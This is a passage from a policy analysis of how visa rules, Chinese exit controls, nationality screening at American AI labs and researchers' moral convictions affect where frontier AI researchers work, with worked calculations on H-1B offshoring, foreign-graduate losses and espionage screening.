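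Fewer foreigners may also be entering American physics departments. In 2026, more than 40 per cent of doctoral programmes in physics and astronomy reported both fewer applications from foreign students and fewer offers to them. Visa rules and news coverage may explain the drop in applications, but universities decide how many offers to make. A department that has lost its grants will admit fewer students regardless of how many visas consulates issue.

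### When companies hire abroad

The strongest research concerns the limit on H-1B visas. In 2004 the yearly number available to companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000 because a temporary increase expired, and Congress then added 20,000 for holders of advanced American degrees. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Glennon combined visa records with data on the foreign branches of American multinationals. She compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1Bs with companies that had not, before and after the cut. She also used the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, which randomly determined how many workers each company could bring in.

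Both methods showed that companies that couldn't get visas hired more people at their branches abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. Glennon estimates that multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for each rejected visa, and that the most international companies hired about 0.9. The lotteries make this strong evidence by the standard above. The evidence covers all H-1B occupations, most of them far from AI research, but the companies that hire most AI researchers are among the most international in the world.

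The result means that a company's loss can differ from its country's. Suppose Google wants to hire a researcher from Bangalore, can't get her a US visa and puts her in its Toronto office. Google keeps nearly all of her work, though the distance is inconvenient. Epoch AI's index goes by the builder's country, so on that index she still adds to the American lead. A headcount by workplace shows a loss for the United States and a gain for Canada, as does any measure of the taxes she pays, the students she advises or the company she may found.

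In 2007 Microsoft announced a development centre near Vancouver, which was a reasonable substitute for Seattle for the company. It said the centre would help it recruit people whom American immigration limits had shut out.

The location of a company's foreign branch matters more if it is in a rival country. ResNet came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and Kaiming He's three coauthors later joined Chinese AI companies without having to leave China. From Seattle, they would have had to leave the United States to do the same, and judging by the hundred researchers Sheehan and Zhuang studied, few do. So if an American company hires in Beijing the people it couldn't bring to California, a limit on H-1Bs may hurt the company little in the short run but hurt the United States a good deal.

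Other economists have used the same lotteries to study what companies gain from visas. Doran, Gelber and Isen, in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, found that companies that won an extra H-1B in the lotteries for 2006 and 2007 hired fewer other workers and produced no detectable increase in patents. Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner found that start-ups with better luck in the lottery were more likely to raise further money and to go public or be sold. An additional engineer may matter much more to a young company with ambitious plans than to an average one. AI laboratories are more like the start-ups, though neither study looked at them separately.

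### A third fewer foreign graduates

Projections of future losses depend on what the forecaster assumes. The most detailed one on foreign students is *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026), a study for the National Academies. Michael Clemens is an economist at George Mason University, and his co-authors work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that argues for more skilled immigration. They ask what would happen if the number of foreign graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) who enter the American workforce fell by a third and stayed there.

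The calculation has five steps.

1. In 2023 the United States employed 7,837,989 people with at least a bachelor's degree in STEM jobs. Of these, 1,464,701, or 18.7 per cent, were foreign-born people with American degrees. With a third fewer of them, the workforce would be 6.2 per cent smaller. Among workers with doctorates the foreign-born, American-trained share is 34.6 per cent, so the loss would be 11.5 per cent.
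2. Those STEM workers are 4.7 per cent of the whole labour force, so losing 6.2 per cent of them lowers their share by about 0.29 percentage points.
3. Peri, Shih and Sparber studied American cities between 1990 and 2010. By Clemens and colleagues' reading of their results, each additional percentage point of foreign STEM workers in the labour force raises annual productivity growth by 0.27 to 0.54 points. A loss of 0.29 points would then cut growth by 0.08 to 0.16 points a year.
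4. After ten years, the economy would be 0.79 to 1.57 per cent smaller than otherwise.
5. In an economy of $30.4 trillion, that is $240 billion to $481 billion a year.

A milder scenario, in which the number of graduates falls by a tenth, gives a loss of $72 billion to $145 billion.

The cut of one third is an assumption. Clemens, Neufeld and Nice described it as an informative scenario, not a prediction, in the 2025 draft of *Brain Freeze*. In the 2026 version they call it a conservative estimate and support it in two ways.

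In a pair of surveys from August and September 2025, prospective students put their chance of enrolling in the United States at 67 per cent on average. The figure fell to 57 per cent if the government stopped admitting students for the full length of their course, and to 48 per cent if it abolished practical training. Clemens and colleagues describe these as falls of 16 and 29 percentage points, but the differences are 10 and 19 points, and their numbers make sense only as percentages of the original 67. Among current students and postdocs, about half said that they would not have come under the new rules. These surveys are weak evidence of how many would really stay away, because recruitment firms and scientific societies distributed the questionnaires, so the respondents are not a random sample, and people who want to keep a benefit have a reason to say that they would leave without it.

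The other support for the one-third estimate is a calculation of what would happen if the government abolished practical training and applications didn't fall. Of every 100 foreign STEM graduates, about 48 now get a work visa, about 14 of them directly and 34 after a period of practical training. Clemens and colleagues assume that half of the 34 would find a sponsor without the training. That would leave 31 with work visas, a fall of 35 per cent. But the half is a guess. If three quarters found a sponsor, the fall would be 18 per cent, and if none did, it would be 71 per cent.

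The dollar estimate applies the full 6.2 per cent loss to the first ten years, but that figure describes a workforce that has been missing a third of its foreign graduates for about twenty years. If the shortage grew evenly over twenty years, it would average a quarter of its final size during the first decade. By the same arithmetic, the annual loss after ten years would be $60 billion to $120 billion.

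The result also depends on nobody replacing the missing graduates. To test this, Clemens and colleagues look at 2008, when the Bush administration extended practical training for STEM graduates from 12 months to 29. The programme had six times as many STEM graduates in 2019 as in 2007, but the number of H-1Bs open to companies didn't change. If American-trained graduates and foreign-trained workers had been competing for a fixed number of places, one group should have lost out. Instead, a larger share of graduates went on to an H-1B than before, and arrivals from abroad were not noticeably lower between 2011 and 2017. Clemens and colleagues attribute this to universities and non-profit institutes, which can hire outside the H-1B limit.

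That may be right for the workforce as a whole, but it is less reassuring for private AI companies, which do face the limit. Companies use all 85,000 places every year, so if fewer Stanford graduates apply, other foreigners will take those places and the number of H-1B workers in companies will hardly change. Clemens and colleagues accept that some of this would happen, and expect the replacements to be less productive on average. Data on the whole STEM workforce can't show how much less productive they would be at a frontier lab.

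A calculation limited to computing doctorates gives a better idea of what is at stake for AI. Temporary visa holders earned 58 per cent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, according to *The United States Should Retain International Graduates*, from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. If a third of them disappeared and nobody replaced them, the country would award about 19 per cent fewer of these doctorates. That is more than the 11.5 per cent loss among all workers with STEM doctorates, and it would happen within about six years, the length of a doctorate. However, this calculation is about the number of people with the right training, while premise 1 is about a small group at the top.

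### China's foreign recruits

China has drawn few foreigners by any measure. The figure newspapers quote most is Ma and Yang's ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China. The ratio compares two groups of residents, most of whom may have moved long before 2025, but some newspapers misread it. Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a story from an Indian news agency, describes one researcher moving to China for every thirty who work in America.

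The 30-to-1 ratio also reflects how many researchers each country produces. Some 1,260 of the traced NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees, or 21 per cent, work in the United States. The ratio implies that about 42 of those with American first degrees, or 3 per cent, work in China. A researcher with a Chinese first degree is therefore about seven times as likely to work in the United States as one with an American first degree is to work in China. The true gap is probably wider, since some of the 42 are presumably Chinese citizens who returned home.

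The ratio doesn't measure the K visa's effect, because researchers submitted their papers for NeurIPS 2025 in May of that year and China opened the visa in October. China offered generous research grants before then, and The Straits Times dates its opening to foreign researchers to the past two years, so the low figure is some evidence that money alone doesn't attract many people. The 2026 conference is the first that could show an effect of the visa, but a rise would be hard to interpret. The United States tightened its own rules in the same months, and someone who chose China over the United States may have done so because of either change. The clearest sign that the K visa works would be more arrivals from countries whose citizens had no particular difficulty with American visas.

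### Training a rival

The main argument for keeping Chinese students out is that American universities are training the people who will build China's AI. Sheehan and Zhuang's study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined this claim. Supporters of restriction can point to Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh. The Hoover Institution reports that most of DeepSeek's American-trained authors went back to China, however long they had stayed.

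Whether a ban would help the United States in relative terms depends on what the students would do otherwise. Suppose that a researcher who trains in China and stays there adds 1 to China's strength, and that an American doctorate makes the same person worth *m*, wherever she later works. Let *r* be the chance that she returns to China. If America keeps her out, the gap between the two countries moves by 1 in China's favour. If America admits her, the gap moves in America's favour by

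(1 − *r*) × *m* − *r* × *m* = (1 − 2*r*) × *m*

on average. As long as *r* is below one half this is positive, and admitting her is the better choice for America however much its training improves her. If *m* is 2, admitting her remains better until *r* reaches three quarters, because the ban also leaves China with a researcher. Sheehan and Zhuang found that ten of their hundred went to China, and 83 per cent of recent Chinese science and engineering doctorates were still in America after five years. The return rate would have to rise several times over before a general ban made sense on these terms.

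Someone who favours restriction could raise reasonable objections to this sum, but they support keeping particular people out of particular laboratories better than they support banning a nationality. The sum leaves out secrets. An engineer who takes home a frontier lab's unpublished methods may be worth more to China than many graduates with ordinary knowledge, and a single theft could outweigh many honest careers. The people who return may also be unusually able, as Yang was, in which case counting them understates China's gain. And the return rate may already be higher for students who arrive now than for those of 2019. The 2020 proclamation falls between excluding individuals and banning a nationality. It targets institutions with military ties, whose graduates may be more likely to return, but does not take into account what each applicant would study.

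In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (2026), a paper for the Quincy Institute, which favours restraint in American foreign policy, Denis Simon argues that the United States gains more from Chinese students than China does. He says that they staff its laboratories, help to teach its undergraduates and mostly stay during their most productive years, and that those who go home leave behind the papers, patents and code they produced. He accepts that theft is a real risk and wants tight controls in clearly defined fields with military uses, and openness elsewhere. Clemens and colleagues report that 70 per cent of the American AI companies with the most venture capital have a founder who first came to the country as a student.

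Simon also claims, less convincingly, that restriction speeds up China's effort to do without American universities. By his own account, China has been expanding its universities since the late 1990s, when the United States was welcoming growing numbers of Chinese students, and the growth in Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors depends on that expansion. American restrictions may have given Chinese leaders another reason to continue, but they would very probably have continued anyway. The expansion also weakens the case for restriction, because China loses less from being shut out of American universities if it can train its own researchers.

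### Jobs for citizens

The other argument for restriction is that it protects American workers. The official who runs the American immigration agency has said that work permits for foreign graduates push down wages, and the Trump administration presents the H-1B fee as protection for American workers. The lottery study by Doran, Gelber and Isen gives the argument some support, since companies that won a visa hired fewer other workers. A large fee is also a fairly sensible way to stop companies from using H-1Bs as a source of cheap labour, if that is the aim, because $100,000 matters little to a company that pays a researcher a million dollars a year but a lot to a contractor that pays a programmer $80,000.

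A fee favors employers with more money. Universities are exempt from the H-1B limit but were not exempt from the fee, and a department that pays a postdoctoral researcher $70,000 can't afford it. A start-up with five employees would struggle to pay it too. The fee would protect few jobs at frontier labs, which compete for a small number of people and would hire more if they could. It would also make hiring harder at universities and start-ups, where many of those people begin their careers. Glennon's findings suggest that some of the protected jobs would move abroad anyway.

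Clemens and colleagues argue that foreign students don't take university places from Americans. They cite several national studies that found no such effect, and others in which foreign students' fees paid for more places for everyone. They acknowledge an exception at the most selective universities, where the number of places is fixed, but treat it as irrelevant to the national total. For AI, that exception may matter most. A doctoral programme in machine learning at Stanford or Berkeley admits few students a year, so each foreigner it admits takes a place from someone else. A displaced American may well end up in a good programme elsewhere, and Stanford would have a weaker class if it had fewer applicants to choose from. But Americans are more likely to stay in the country, which would partly make up for the weaker class.

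ITIF proposes giving foreign graduates green cards faster so that more of them stay. Chinese citizens wait about five years for one and Indian citizens about twelve. A shorter queue would probably help less than one might expect. Chinese and Indian graduates face the longest waits, yet they are much more likely than Europeans, who hardly have to wait, to be in the United States five years after their doctorates. The queue may do more harm in the following five years, when the Indian stay rate drops. It also keeps people tied to an employer when they might otherwise start a company.

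## When states and employers restrict researchers by nationality

Visa rules decide which foreigners can enter a country, and other rules restrict researchers who are already there. These restrictions reflect the nationality preferences of states and employers, which researchers have to work around. A government can use exit controls to stop its own citizens from leaving, and a laboratory can check people's backgrounds before giving them access to confidential work. Either can also exclude a nationality outright, as NASA did in September 2025 when it barred Chinese citizens with valid American visas from its buildings and networks. Anthropic's decision that month to stop selling to companies with majority Chinese owners was based on ownership, so a German who worked for one lost access too. Shares that staff forfeit if they leave early are a gentler way to retain people and apply regardless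 of nationality.

### Permission to leave China

Beijing has for years controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (May 2026) reports that officials have extended the practice to private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Founders, researchers and executives now need approval to go abroad if the government considers their AI work strategically important. Officials choose them based on their importance to the country as well as their rank and employer. It is unclear how many people this covers.

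China tightened its travel controls in stages. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, and some engineers had to report foreign trips but did not need approval. Controls at DeepSeek followed early in 2026, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that top researchers are now being asked to hand their passports to their employers. In late September officials told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site summarising a later Bloomberg report. An executive whose family cannot leave has a strong reason to return. These reports rest on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

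The best-known case involves Manus, an AI company that started in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says (2)* (2026) reports that China's economic planning commission summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing in March. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that a month later the government demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

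China's new exit and entry regulation, in force since 15 September 2026, is narrower than these reports might suggest. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in English. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no time limit on this ban, whereas people who have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud are barred from leaving for six months to three years. Under Article 6, officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, except in cases involving national security or a criminal investigation, when they may skip this.

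Lawyers disagree somewhat about how far Article 4 goes. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, conclude that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval, and that officials may not stop someone solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, reads it as a clear basis for exit bans on national-security grounds even when nobody has broken an export rule. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading, since this part of Article 4 applies only to people who have broken a rule. But an AI engineer could still be stopped from leaving, because an older law allows central government departments to stop any citizen whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests.

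The travel approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek can't come from Article 4, because they began months before it took effect and cover people who aren't accused of an offence, as well as some of their children. They probably rest on the older law or on informal arrangements between officials and companies.

Article 4 matters more for someone who wants to change jobs. Song and Guan warn companies that a conversation or a remote login could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and they advise a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. An engineer who explains a controlled method to her new colleagues in California may break the export rules and lose the right to leave China the next time she visits her parents. Investment rules that took effect in July also restrict sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs'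 *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Together, the two sets of rules would make it much harder for another company to do what Manus did.

### Shares that reward staying

Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to keep them, as American laboratories do. The shares usually vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments over several years. An engineer granted shares worth 8 million yuan that vest equally over four years would forfeit 6 million yuan's worth if she left after one year. If the company is private, she may also have trouble selling the rest until it lists on a stock exchange or offers to buy her shares.

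A rival can still hire her by paying her the 6 million. If she turns down that offer, she has shown that she prefers the job in Hangzhou with its shares. No offer from abroad could hire away an engineer whom the government refuses to let leave, so staying doesn't show that the engineer prefers the job.

Shares also retain people best when the company is doing well. An engineer at a laboratory whose models are falling behind has less to lose by leaving, so retention through equity is partly a result of success in AI as well as a possible cause of it. Travel controls make the shares less attractive, because someone considering an offer from DeepSeek has to weigh the loss of freedom to travel. Damien Ma, whom Nusca quotes, thinks that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. The data don't test this directly, but the timing is consistent with it, since China's retention rate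 had already risen considerably when officials began to require approvals.

### Nationality in American laboratories

American rules on nationality are strictest in government work. The government grants security clearances only to citizens, apart from rare, limited permits for foreigners with unusual expertise. Companies generally need a licence to show military technical data to a foreigner, though green-card holders count as Americans for this purpose. Commercial export controls work similarly. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats it as an export to China.

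Most work at frontier labs is not classified, and for this work the law limits whom employers can turn away. They may not reject someone for having been born in China, but they have more freedom to reject people on temporary visas, whom the ban on citizenship discrimination mostly doesn't protect. Google and OpenAI had begun to screen staff and applicants more closely by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. After DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, OpenAI increased its vetting and tightened limits on who could see sensitive information, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

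The public does not know how much this screening depends on nationality. In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to ask about it. Their questions included how many Chinese citizens each company employed and how it vetted people with privileged access (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026).

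The government came closer to a ban in June. On the 12th, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but the industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order. Only a little over a third of America's NeurIPS authors earned their first degree in the country. Many of the others have since become citizens, but a ban would still have kept a large part of the research staff from their work. A milder presidential memorandum from early June offers government help with vetting to companies that want it.

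On 21 July, the House Intelligence Committee heard from former officials about spying on US AI labs. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that China's intelligence service would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, described Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms, and said that counterintelligence had lagged behind the threat. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, also criticised the looser limits on chip exports to China. Defense One's account includes no new case of a spy in an AI lab.

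### The espionage argument

The case for screening researchers by nationality has three premises: a foreign government can pressure its citizens abroad, AI labs hold secrets worth stealing, and screening prevents enough leaks to outweigh its drawbacks.

There is good evidence that China can pressure people abroad. It was able to hold the Manus founders by summoning them to Beijing, even though they lived in Singapore. A 2017 Chinese law also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. But the pressure works mainly through relatives and visits home, and nationality is a poor guide to whether someone has family in China or travels there. A naturalised American with parents in Wuhan is much more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto. Some people also steal without being pressured.

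Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, seems to have been one of them. Feith recalls in his testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material while secretly building a business in China. Prosecutors said that he copied the material into a notes application, converted it to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, and that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Google could have looked for such behaviour in any employee. Feith's own list of what security should cover includes privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, but not nationality, and he adds that civil liberties need protecting.

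Few people doubt that the labs' secrets are valuable. Feith compares the labs with the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained within a few years. But employees are only one way to get them. Excluding Chinese staff would not stop hackers from breaking in from abroad, or Chinese companies from training their own models on the outputs of American ones, which Feith says they do through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

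The premise about cost is the weakest. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, including 200 Chinese citizens, and that one in 200 of the Chinese citizens would pass on secrets, compared with one in 2,000 of the others. On average, there would be 1 leaker among the Chinese citizens and 0.4 among the others.

| Policy | Expected leakers | Chance of at least one | Researchers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 1.4 | 75% | 0 |
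| Exclude all Chinese citizens | 0.4 | 33% | 200 |
| Monitor everyone, stopping two thirds of leakers | 0.47 | 37% | 0 |

These rates are invented, and they assume that Chinese citizens are ten times as likely to leak as their colleagues. Even with that assumption, the ban removes 199 honest researchers for every leaker and leaves a one-in-three chance of a leak. Monitoring everyone does nearly as well in this example without removing anybody. However, some staff would resent it, and nobody knows whether a lab could catch two thirds of its leakers.

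The American government's prosecutions suggest that guilty researchers are hard to identify. Under the China Initiative, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and American citizen, in January 2021 with concealing Chinese ties in a grant application. They dropped the case a year later because they could no longer prove it. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen at the University of Tennessee, after a first jury failed to reach a verdict. In 2024, an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that nearly nine in ten of the initiative's defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter of those charged had been convicted. Some of the others were abroad, where prosecutors could not reach them, so defendants who weren't convicted were not necessarily innocent.

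Most of the professors' cases concerned disclosure forms rather than stolen secrets, and university research is largely public, so their acquittals show little about the risk at a company with unpublished training methods. The acquittals do show that the FBI, even with search warrants and access to e-mail, mistook ordinary academic ties for something worse, and a company's personnel department is unlikely to judge better.

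Such mistakes also affect people who are never charged. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. About three fifths had thought about leaving the country, although nearly nine in ten wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped distribute the survey, so worried people were probably more likely to answer. Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred researchers mostly stayed, which suggests that thinking about leaving seldom led to leaving.

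When a suspected person does leave, the loss can be large. In 1950 the American government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Caltech rocket scientist who had applied for citizenship the year before, over alleged Communist ties. When he decided to return to China, officials kept him in the United States until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He then led the development of China's missiles. A lab that shut its Chinese staff out of its newest models would take a similar risk, since they would have good reason to look for other jobs and would still remember what they had learned.

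### What staying shows when people can't leave

A headcount in 1954 would have included Qian among the Chinese scientists who had stayed in America, although he had tried to leave four years earlier. Exit controls cause the same error in counts of researchers in China. Suppose that 100 people at a Hangzhou company have good offers from abroad and 20 want to accept. If all are free to go, 80 stay. If officials stop 15 of the 20 from leaving, 95 stay. Anyone who assumes that researchers work where they want to will then conclude that they have become more attached to home, even though 15 of the 95 wanted to leave.

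The NeurIPS figures for 2025 are largely unaffected by this problem, because they predate the reports of compulsory approval. Later counts may not be distorted much either. If 200 of the traced authors in China needed approval and all of them would otherwise have left, China's retention rate without the requirement would be about 66 per cent instead of 69. But the officials' list consists of the people premise 1 is about, so the fact that the head of a leading Chinese laboratory still works in Beijing in late 2026 is now weak evidence that he wants to.

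Under these rules, a Chinese researcher who moves from Google to DeepSeek risks being unable to leave China again, so her return implies a stronger preference for the job or the country than the same move did in 2023. The same risk may keep a researcher in California who would like to go home for a few years but not for good.

The rules may also change the stage of their careers at which people leave. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with global ambitions may now have to choose earlier, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. An analyst at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, instead expects elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers find it harder (*The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, 2026). That prediction fits visa rules better than China's exit controls, which restrict the elite first. If Bloomberg is right, departures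 will rise among young Chinese researchers and fall among senior ones, and the overall retention rate could stay the same.

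## Choosing an employer on moral or political grounds

An engineer in Hangzhou who dislikes what her employer does can move to another Chinese company, but she can't easily move abroad if officials control her travel. An engineer in San Francisco has more choice because the labs there take different public positions on weapons and safety. Several well-known researchers have refused work, resigned or changed employers because of those differences. Premise 3 covers such convictions as well as national ties.

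Researchers can act on their convictions in three ways:

- refusing: they keep their jobs but won't do a particular kind of work, and may press the company to turn it down
- leaving: they resign over the company's conduct and stop building frontier models
- founding or joining a rival: they take the same skills to a lab whose conduct they prefer

When staff refuse to work on a project, their company may lose a contract, but it keeps the staff, so its ability to build models barely changes. The country loses something only if no other domestic company takes the work. When a researcher leaves frontier work, her company and her country both lose her contribution, minus whatever a replacement can do. When she joins a rival in the same city, only the balance between companies shifts. Founding a new lab also shifts that balance, but founders usually leave in a group, and the country ends up with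 one more competitor.

People who change employers on principle often benefit financially, which makes their motives hard to judge. Someone who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2021 gave up a stake in one company and received a stake in another that later became very valuable. The move alone doesn't show how much pay they would have given up for their principles. Resigning without a better job lined up is stronger evidence that someone acted on principle.

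### What researchers said about military work in 2019 and 2020

The two surveys that bear most directly on defence work are dated, since both predate ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine. The first is *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* by CSET's Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020). The title quotes respondents' reasons for and against taking a military contract. Between March and May 2020, CSET wrote to about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and 160 replied. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38 per cent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and under a quarter were negative.

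The negative group was therefore about thirty people. Sampling error could move the 38 per cent by eight points either way, and the 4 per cent response rate could have biased it by more. To check whether the subject had put people off, Aiken and colleagues left defence out of some invitations, and the response rate didn't change. That is mildly reassuring, but they accept that people who ignored the survey may think differently from those who answered.

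The respondents cared a good deal about what the military would do with their work. They preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield or back-office ones and were especially positive about basic research. Discomfort with how the department would use the technology was among the most common reasons for refusing. Just over half of the sample had already worked for an employer with defence contracts, and they were more positive than the rest. Experience may have reassured them, or people with objections may have avoided such employers, a moral choice that would not show up in protests.

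The second survey covers researchers more directly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports answers to other questions from the 2019 conference survey in which Zwetsloot and colleagues asked about migration, so the respondents are the same 524 authors. Of these, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to build autonomous weapons, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in public.

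An engineer could agree with the majority in both surveys, because one asked about defence money in general and the other about a particular weapon. The samples also differed. Four fifths of CSET's respondents who reported a citizenship were American, while the conference authors came from all over the world.

The conference authors had little trust in the armed forces to shape AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), those who worked in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56. The authors gave the United Nations 1.74, and the public gave it 1.06. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored fairly well, and the Chinese companies scored below every American one except Facebook.

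These answers differed somewhat by country of first degree. Authors with American first degrees trusted the Chinese government, military and technology companies significantly less than authors with Chinese first degrees did. But the Chinese-educated group also trusted Western companies more than the American-educated group did. This fits the careers of people who left China to work for Google, and doesn't look like simple national loyalty.

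The researchers surveyed also cared less than the public about reducing the risks of US–China competition over AI. They rated its importance at 1.77 out of 3, the lowest of thirteen issues, while the public rated it at 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the wording lowered the researchers' score, since respondents may have thought the risk was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. If the figure is even roughly right, few researchers in 2019 chose an employer to help one country beat the other.

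CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the 2020 results with those of a second survey of technology workers. Most respondents in both surveys were willing to work on defence projects. On safety, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. In that survey, 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research, compared with 68 per cent of the 2019 conference authors. A four-point difference between two separate samples is too small to count as a change, so a sudden shift in the profession's views probably doesn't explain why resignations over safety became front-page news in 2026.

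### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Department of Defense started Project Maven, which uses computer vision to detect and classify objects in military imagery, and gave Google an 18-month contract to work on it. The next year more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Some staff staged a walkout, and about a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract or support the use of AI in weapons.

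The signatories were under 4 per cent of the roughly 85,000 staff of Google's parent company, so a small minority changed the policy of one of the strongest AI companies in the world. The contract was small by Google's standards, and the company's research didn't suffer.

Google's refusal hardly changed the country's position. Other American companies, notably Palantir, took on the work, and the armed forces now use Maven widely. In February 2025, less than seven years after pledging not to develop AI for weapons, Google removed the pledge from its AI principles. That summer it accepted a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The refusal may have delayed Maven by some months while new contractors learned the job, and the armed forces probably had weaker computer vision during that time, but any objectors who wanted to stop the United States from using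 AI in war failed.

A protest at Microsoft in the same year failed altogether. Employees asked the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing project, but Aiken and colleagues recount that Microsoft kept its bid and won the contract in October 2019. One likely reason is that JEDI was worth up to $10 billion, a thousand times the reported value of Google's first Maven contract, so giving in to employees could have cost Microsoft far more than it cost Google.

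Employees may also have less power than they had then. JS Tan, a labour organiser interviewed in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), dates the change to 2022. Until then, he says, technology workers were in such demand that employers often lived up to their progressive values to keep them. Higher interest rates then made companies less generous, and many laid off staff, including AI ethics teams. Tan is an interested party, but his account is plausible for ordinary programmers. It fits frontier AI researchers less well, because companies still compete fiercely for them, and losing ten of them over a contract would be a serious problem for a lab.

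### The founding of Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, also in San Francisco. They wanted a lab that gave more weight to safety as its models grew. Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to build your own. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the language model on which ChatGPT later built, had 31 authors. Six of them, including the first author, Tom Brown, were among Anthropic's founders.

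The founders' convictions put Anthropic at a disadvantage at first. By its own account, the company had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it for fear of speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the first Anthropic model that many testers ranked level with OpenAI's best. But when Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, it took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI, which the founders had left.

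The founding of Anthropic is the strongest support for the idea that researchers' values can change which company leads. If Amodei and his colleagues had been content at OpenAI, Anthropic would not exist. Values also seem to have helped Anthropic recruit. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. That year *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, said that some jobs at such companies might be among the best for reducing the risks of AI, because so much of the safety, governance and security work is done there.

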